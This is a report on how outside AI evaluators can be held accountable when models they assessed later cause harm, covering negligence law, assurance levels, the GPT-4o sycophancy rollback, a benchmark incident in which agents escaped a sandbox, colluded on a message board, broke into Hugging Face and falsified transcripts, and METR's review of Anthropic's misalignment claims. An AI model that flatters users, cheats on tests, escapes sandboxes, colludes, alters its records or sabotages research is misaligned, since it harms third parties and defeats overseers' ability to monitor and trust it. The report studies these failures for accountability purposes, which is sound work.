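# Holding AI evaluators accountable when models they assessed later cause incidents

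## What AI evaluators do and how they can be held to account

AI evaluators are people or organizations, outside the team that built a model, who test it or review its developer's claims about its safety. They focus on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, and do much of their work shortly before release. Some failures become apparent only after the public has the model. People who suffer harm may then ask whether the evaluator should have caught the problem, and whether it should pay compensation, lose business or lose its right to practise. The answers depend largely on what the evaluator set out to check and what it told others they could rely on, not just on whether harm occurred.

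### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. For example, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. They found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation result describes one model under particular conditions, and it need not include a view on whether the developer should release the model.

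An audit checks a developer or its claims against a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. The auditor reads records and interviews staff as well as running tests. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It went through the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier AI audits and place it at the lowest of the four levels they propose.

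A certification is a formal statement, meant for others to rely on, that a product or an organization meets a standard. The clearest example at AI companies is the ISO 27001 certificate, an ordinary computer security certificate that covers how a company manages sensitive information. It does not cover whether a chatbot will help somebody write a computer virus. Some policy proposals would extend certification to models themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* explains that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would certify models against specific claims or requirements. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses or designates for this purpose.

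Any of these can serve as a clearance, meaning a statement that others rely on as a reason to release or use a product. Most AI evaluators today aim only to report what they tested and what they found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. The scope of an evaluation means its limits: which version of the model the evaluators tested, for which risks and uses, with how much access, and how extensively.

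### Who tests frontier models, and on whose terms

At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field had a few hundred full-time staff, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specializes in deceptive behaviour by models. SecureBio tests for biological risks. The UK institute is much larger than any of these, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In the United States, government evaluators work in the Commerce Department, and their political independence is in doubt. Officials at the department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Commercial contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems.

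Demand for AI evaluators rose sharply in the second half of 2026. AI agents attacked business and government websites while they were being tested for hacking ability, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside audits (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by late September. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The White House had a voluntary framework and preferred to let the industry police itself.

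For now, the developer usually chooses its evaluator. They negotiate a confidential contract that sets the scope of the evaluation, the evaluator's access and what the evaluator may publish. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception, because companies that sign it must undergo independent outside evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

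Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from AI developers. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it still has critics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the top companies. Staff move between the groups and the companies, and the experts mostly know each other. Evaluators also depend on developers for future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on evaluators, told a reporter that evaluators admit to being careful "because we want them to let us back in".

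Most evaluators get only black-box access, which means they send the model inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written chain of reasoning, and white-box access includes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Brundage and colleagues found that testing windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often shrank to days. Developers sometimes updated a model during testing, which invalidated earlier results. Companies have since promised more access, including to their operations, but access does not guarantee evidence, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

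How far an evaluator can be held to account also depends on who controls the equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. In a 2025 exercise by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show Kenya running any models. After an incident, it would be hard to blame an evaluator in that position for how someone else ran its tests.

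### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still slip through | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
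| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
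| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

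The assurance level affects how much an auditor is to blame for missing a developer's lie. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so it can be deceived without being careless. An AAL-3 auditor should catch the same lie, and would have to explain a failure to notice it. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap" because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Stating the assurance level might narrow that gap for AI audits if people read it. The scheme is still a proposal, and if an evaluator states no level, a court has to work out from the contract and the report how much the evaluator was vouching for.

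### Four ways to hold an evaluator to account

People who suffered harm can sue the evaluator for damages, usually for negligence. They must show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group, and that its breach of that duty caused the harm. They could also allege wilful misconduct, for example that the evaluator knowingly published a false result, but then they have to prove intent, which is much harder. Either way, the case begins only if a victim learns that an evaluator was involved and can afford to litigate.

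A client's claim for breach of contract is legally simpler. The client must show that the evaluator failed to do something it had promised, such as run an agreed set of tests, and must prove its loss if it wants compensation. But the client is normally the developer. It may have wanted a narrow scope, and suing after an incident would draw attention to its own decision to release the model. It may be more eager to sue over a harsh report than a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears being sued by a company whose share price fell after an honest finding.

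Journalists, customers, insurers or rival evaluators can damage an evaluator's reputation without going to court or proving anything to a legal standard, but they need to know who tested what. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, often leave out the outside testers' methods and sometimes their names. The effect of a damaged reputation also depends on whose good opinion the evaluator needs. Where developers pick their own testers, an evaluator known for leniency could lose the public's respect and still keep its clients.

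A regulator or accrediting body can take away an evaluator's licence, if it has one, but must show that the evaluator broke the licence's conditions, for instance on competence or conflicts of interest. It doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, so it can act on poor work before an incident. Brundage and colleagues want a body for AI modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's credentials and impose fines. In January 2026 a general accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors was still a recommendation. California took a step towards one in September, when its governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and create a registry of evaluators.

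### A negligence claim, element by element

Damages are the only remedy that would compensate victims directly, but they would be hard to win, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer gives an evaluator three weeks of black-box access to a new model. The evaluator reports that it found no serious cyber risk, and the developer releases the model. Four months later, a criminal gang uses it to break into a hospital group's computers, costing the group $40 million. The group sues the evaluator. Its claim fails unless it proves duty, breach, causation and damage.

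The hospital group would first have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care. The evaluator had a contract with the developer but none with the hospitals, which may never have heard of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that developers owe a duty of care to their customers and may owe one to third parties. An evaluator is more removed from those third parties, since it neither built nor sold the model. Courts have faced a similar problem with company auditors, whose reports reach far more people than the client, and have often limited who can sue. The hospital group would have a better case if it had bought the model because of the report and the evaluator had known that it would. But the attackers chose the model, and the group did not rely on the report.

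Breach means that the evaluator's conduct fell below a reasonable standard. American courts sometimes approach this through the Hand formula, which takes its name from the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

In practice, the outcome depends on how far the precaution would have lowered P, the probability of harm. Suppose two more weeks of testing with the model's safeguards switched off would have cost $150,000 and cut the chance of a $40 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $40 million, or $400,000, so skipping the tests was unreasonable. If the tests would have cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving falls to $40,000, and skipping them was reasonable.

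The case can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows well. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), internal risk assessments might supply the estimates, and a claimant could demand them during a lawsuit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises a more basic objection, that weighing harm against benefit is dangerous when developers can claim to foresee the benefits accurately and plead that the harms were unforeseeable. The objection is weaker when applied to an evaluator, because its job was to foresee this particular harm.

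In a more established profession, a court could also ask what the profession's own rules required. AI evaluation has few settled rules, and this is probably the weakest part of the claim after duty. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different threat models and scoring methods, and often don't state what would count as a pass or a fail. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) write in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that AI auditing developed without clear mandates and varies widely in rigour. Of the 58 documents they reviewed on audits that look beyond the model to the systems around it, nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualized an approach instead of applying an existing one. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which Adan and colleagues describe as setting minimum conditions for access, resources,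 freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Conditions of that sort don't settle how many attacks a tester must try before reporting that it found no serious risk.

The evaluator could argue that three weeks of black-box testing is standard practice, which would help but would not be a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, in which the court found a breach of the duty of care even though going without one was common practice. The hospital group could also borrow an argument from *Operational Agency*, which treats a developer's failure to carry out rigorous adversarial testing as strong evidence of breach. The evaluator could reply that, unlike a developer, it did not control the access or the timetable.

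The evaluator did control its own wording, and a claimant might do best to attack that. "No serious cyber risk" sounds like a fact about the model, but three weeks of tests can support only a statement about the tests. The sample AAL-1 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues gives the duration and the type of access before stating that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An evaluator that tested competently and worded its conclusion this way would be much harder to sue.

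To prove causation, the group must show that better work by the evaluator would have prevented the loss. If the evaluator had found and reported the danger, the developer might have fixed the model, as developers did after the British and American government tests, or released it anyway. The gang might have used another model. The developer might also have changed the software around the model after the test, so the evaluator never saw the version used in the attack. Evaluators add another party to those that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as sharing responsibility for AI harms: developers, application builders, deployers and users. The report also notes that these harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices.

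The gang's own crime also complicates causation. A developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks a model, meaning tricks it into ignoring its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation, and an evaluator could argue the same. This defence looks weaker for the evaluator, since it had taken on the job of finding out whether criminals could misuse the model. Both breach and causation are also affected by why the evaluator missed the weakness, for example because it was outside the evaluator's scope or because the developer hid it.

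Damage is the easiest element to prove here, because the hospital group has bills to show. Courts tend to be more cautious about purely financial losses than about injuries, so a patient harmed during the attack might have a stronger case on this point. Collecting the money would be harder. The claim is for $40 million, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay that without insurance. On the estimates above, its fee for the evaluation would have been a few hundred thousand dollars.

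Brundage and colleagues worry that exposure on this scale would lead evaluators to turn down the riskiest models, where outside testing is most valuable. They suggest a safe harbour that would legally protect good-faith work, provided that the auditor follows established best practice and that the developer or the auditor remains liable for the harm. Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators, which would benefit from this protection. The condition is sensible, but it depends on the same professional standards that the hospital group would have looked for.

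## Two AI incidents traced back to what had been tested

An evaluator can fail to warn of a problem for several reasons, only some of which are its own fault. The problem may have been outside the scope of the evaluation, or within it but tested too weakly to show up. It may have stayed hidden from the evaluator, or the developer may have introduced it after the test. The evaluator may also have found the problem but left it out of the report or softened the wording. In other cases, the evaluator reported the problem and the developer ignored the report, but it looks to the public as if the evaluator missed it.

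### Six kinds of miss and the records that separate them

| Kind of miss | Example | Records that would show it | Who is usually at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | A team that tests only for biological risk does not notice that the model is good at fraud | Scope statement and contract | Whoever set the scope; the evaluator too, if its report implied wider coverage |
| Tested too weakly | The evaluator tries a few simple prompts for a danger that takes skill to draw out | Test transcripts, access granted, time spent | The evaluator, unless the developer restricted its time or access |
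| Hidden from the evaluator | The developer withholds reports of earlier misbehaviour, or the model behaves better because it recognizes a test | The developer's answers to questions, set against its internal records | The developer, if it withheld something; possibly nobody, if only the model's behaviour misled the evaluator |
| Introduced after the test | The developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools | Model version and change log | The developer |
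| Found but left out or softened | A draft warns of a serious risk and the final report mentions "some limitations" | Draft findings and the developer's comments | The evaluator, and the developer if it pressed for the change |
| Reported and ignored | The developer receives a clear warning and releases the model unchanged | Final report, the developer's reply, release decision | The developer |

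These explanations can overlap. If a developer allows three days for testing, the testing will probably be weak, but an evaluator that accepts that limit and then writes a confident report shares the blame.

An investigator would want the scope statement, the exact model version, a list of the access granted, the test transcripts, the draft findings and the developer's replies. The version matters because one product name can cover many models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. The access matters because it affects what a result means. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so the scores measure what the model can do but not how well the filters work.

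Drafts matter most when the developer can review the report. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that summer. METR said that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outsider would need the drafts and OpenAI's comments to check that nothing important had changed.

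The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, covers record-keeping and duties after an incident. METR has asked AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The GPT-4o rollback

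OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

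The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

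Before release, OpenAI ran its standard question sets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users, with some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. The results of the question sets and the user trial looked good.

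None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The user trial was a poor substitute for a proper test because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which favor a flattering model if users like flattery.

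OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They talk to each new model before launch, and some were concerned about changes in this one's tone and style. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

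The evaluators in this case were mainly OpenAI's own staff. The company uses outside testers for frontier models and risky new products, but its account mentions none for this update, so apparently no outside evaluator was at fault. If an outside firm had run only the standard question sets, under a contract that did not mention sycophancy, it could have said that the failure was outside its scope. A firm that had promised to assess the model's behaviour in general would have been in a weaker position, because OpenAI concluded that its own behavioural tests were not broad or deep enough.

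The testers' warning is harder to classify. OpenAI weighed it against other evidence and decided the other way, which is not exactly ignoring it. The warning was also vague. A developer can do little with a report that a model feels slightly off, and an evaluator that wrote nothing more could not easily claim later to have reported sycophancy. A few transcripts of the model praising a bad idea, with a note of how often this happened, would have helped OpenAI more and protected the testers better.

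After the rollback, OpenAI said in a public post it was adding sycophancy tests and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a release. Because other developers and evaluators could read the post, an evaluator that overlooked sycophancy in a general review of a chatbot today would have much less excuse than one that did so in April 2025.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

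In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, which could use tools and take many steps on their own, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

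METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about how the benchmark scored them. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave agents assigned those tasks a reason to look for ways to cheat. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. According to KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing.

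In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a timeline that starts two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices message-board activity by an agent and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator-level control of an internal software service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to the evaluation and advise that they need not stop it |
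| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; staff discover the takeover and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking evaluations after adding protections |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the public |

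OpenAI worked with outside advisers from the early days of its response, including the security company CrowdStrike, and agreed on 29 July to an independent investigation by METR (OpenAI, 2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's response. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they do not settle whether anybody at OpenAI was careless. The main public source on that question is OpenAI's own report, which METR did not set out to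 confirm.

METR's access improved during the investigation. In its original two days on site, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR estimates that agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, although every case it found was a small experiment and easy to spot. METR also had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It could not rule out that these agents had misled it. A transcript is less useful for attributing fault if the model under investigation can alter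 it, so evaluators need copies stored where the model cannot reach them.

METR disclosed that it took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

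### Whether any outside evaluator had missed it

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, and no published outside assessment had covered it. So on the public record, no evaluator had examined the model and missed the danger. Published assessments also had not tested whether OpenAI's sandbox could contain many agents working together.

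By contrast, five outside organizations had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, summarizes their work.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Findings most relevant to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological capabilities | None; hacking was outside its scope |
| Irregular, a security company | Offensive hacking ability | About as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, with limitations against well-defended targets |
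| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking ability, sabotage of safety research, and how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour | Attempted cheating in 12% of samples in hacking tests |
| METR | Ability to complete long software tasks | A higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models |

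Two of these evaluators had seen GPT-5.6 Sol behave in ways that resembled the later incident on a smaller scale. When the UK institute gave the model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. METR found so much cheating that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR said neither figure was robust.

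Both organizations reported their findings, and OpenAI published summaries. Neither had predicted an attack on another company, but both had warned that this model sometimes broke a test's rules when it could not pass honestly. To decide whether OpenAI ignored a warning, an investigator would need to know when the company received these findings and whether the staff running ExploitGym saw them. The public documents do not establish either fact. OpenAI also had more direct warnings from its own systems.

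Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol still had limitations against well-defended targets, and within days OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. The break-in does not prove Irregular wrong, because Irregular was assessing GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on Irregular's own sets of challenges. A different model carried out most of the break-in, and hundreds of agents shared what they learned.

METR came closest to clearing OpenAI's internal safety. In its evaluation of 26 June, METR said that OpenAI had detected several kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol and shared the incidents with METR. It called this "a reassuring sign" that the company could also catch more dangerous tendencies, and listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments among its good practices. OpenAI later said that agents had gained control of its internal software service that same day. OpenAI noticed the Hugging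 Face attack only several days after it had ended.

However, METR had not audited the monitoring. It was inferring from incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share, and it added that a normal pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were learning to evade the monitors, because that would require deep access to internal systems. For anyone arguing that METR missed something, the most useful record would be a list of what OpenAI had told it by 26 June, and an important detail would be whether that included the forbidden internet access in May. If METR knew about the access, the reassuring passage would need more explanation; otherwise, the problem was hidden from it.

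### What a clean test result leaves open

Even a competent evaluator with full access can test a dangerous model and see nothing wrong. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of uses. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 trials, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%. If a model failed more often than that, more than 95% of such test series would show at least one failure. An evaluator that sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times in similar ways, a 0.3% rate would produce 30,000 failures.

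The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower that limit to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for tasks in which an agent works for hours.

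An estimate in OpenAI's system card shows how easily a test can miss a rare failure. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. An evaluator that checked 1,000 such replies at random would find no violations about 92% of the time, yet 10 million replies would contain about 860. Most evaluators who ran this test properly would therefore report a clean result, and hundreds of violations would still follow.

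The failure rate in real use can also be higher than the calculation suggests, because test trials are often not independent. An evaluator might write 20 scenarios and reword each one 50 times to get 1,000 trials. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 20 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 14%. The evaluator's report should therefore state the number of different scenarios as well as the total number of trials.

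The public may also use the model in ways that the evaluator did not try. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the data a system receives can shift over time, that users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and that people find new uses for it after release. Developers also build models into larger systems, where a failure may come from another component or from the way the parts fit together. Criminals further increase the difference between testing and actual use, because they choose their prompts deliberately and can repeat and share any that work.

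A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The UK institute found no confirmed cases of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging safety research on its own initiative, but the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 3.2% of those trials. In separate trials where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time, in most cases without telling the user. The institute warned that evaluation awareness and the limited range of scenarios made its results uncertain. OpenAI's summary does not give the number of trials in the first set, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on how often the model would start sabotage on its own.

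Apollo had a related difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them without mentioning it.

The Hugging Face attack shows a further limit of the calculation. The 700 agents that took part exchanged information and persuaded one another to join, so their failures were not independent. Testing one agent 1,000 times, however carefully, would reveal little about how agents influence one another. An evaluator would have to run many agents together, probably for days, to have much chance of seeing similar behaviour.

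### California's lawsuit and the problem of hindsight

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No evaluator is among them. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by interfering with rights shared by a community. It accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety.

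The state wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the court orders and the claim on profits may well matter more to OpenAI.

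OpenAI says that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true. Even if the figures of 80 and 27 are right, they don't show how many of the incidents OpenAI had described to the outside evaluators.

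The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Such claims are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. Someone who knows about the break-in will read the alert of 27 June as an obvious warning, but the staff on duty that day saw it among other alerts and did not know which one would matter. Juries can make the same mistake. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document how they control risks.

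A negligence claim against an evaluator would therefore depend on what a reasonable evaluator could have known at the time. This includes what it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so an evaluator cannot excuse itself by saying it never looked. But later discoveries do not count against it. The same approach is useful for judging OpenAI's decisions, although California's claims rest on other laws.

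OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. But its timeline suggests that the problem was partly foreseeable. By 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations, its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service, which was reason enough to expect that agents might escape again. It was probably harder to foresee that hundreds of them would organize an attack on another company. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Whether they should have depends partly on why the team that noticed similar activity in May had not made its importance clear to them.

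METR's reassuring comment of 26 June should be judged the same way. It looks mistaken now, but METR did not have OpenAI's later timeline. METR stated what it was relying on and what it could not check, which is most of what one can reasonably ask of an evaluator in its position.

In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers may have been less prescient than they look in hindsight. To judge how strong their warning was, we would need to know how often testers had said a model felt slightly off about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they said it about most updates, OpenAI had some reason to discount it. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticize without hindsight, because the company had already identified sycophancy as a risk and told its models to avoid it.

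An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by giving the evaluator's file to experienced reviewers who do not know what happened next. The file should contain only records from before the incident, and the reviewers should also receive files on models that caused no trouble. If they criticize the evaluation of the failed model no more than the other evaluations, the evaluator probably met the standard of the time. Reviewers who had not heard about an incident as famous as the Hugging Face break-in would be hard to find, so the investigator would also have to remove names and dates.

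## How METR's review of Anthropic limits what it vouches for

METR's reassuring comment about OpenAI in June 2026 was one remark in a report on a single model. In October, METR published a fuller opinion on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. METR agreed with Anthropic, but with so many qualifications that it is hard to say what would show that METR was wrong.

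### METR's question, access and answer

METR's review did not cover the parts of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on automated AI research and on chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Other claims concern the models' goals. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to find. Further claims concern safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes, which Anthropic expects would probably stop a misbehaving model before it caused a catastrophe.

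METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. So METR accepted the conclusion but only part of the argument, and the part it accepted, that the models' abilities were limited, will weaken as models improve.

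METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Examples in that version, which Anthropic withheld from the public one, led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could share this judgement, but readers cannot check it against the examples.

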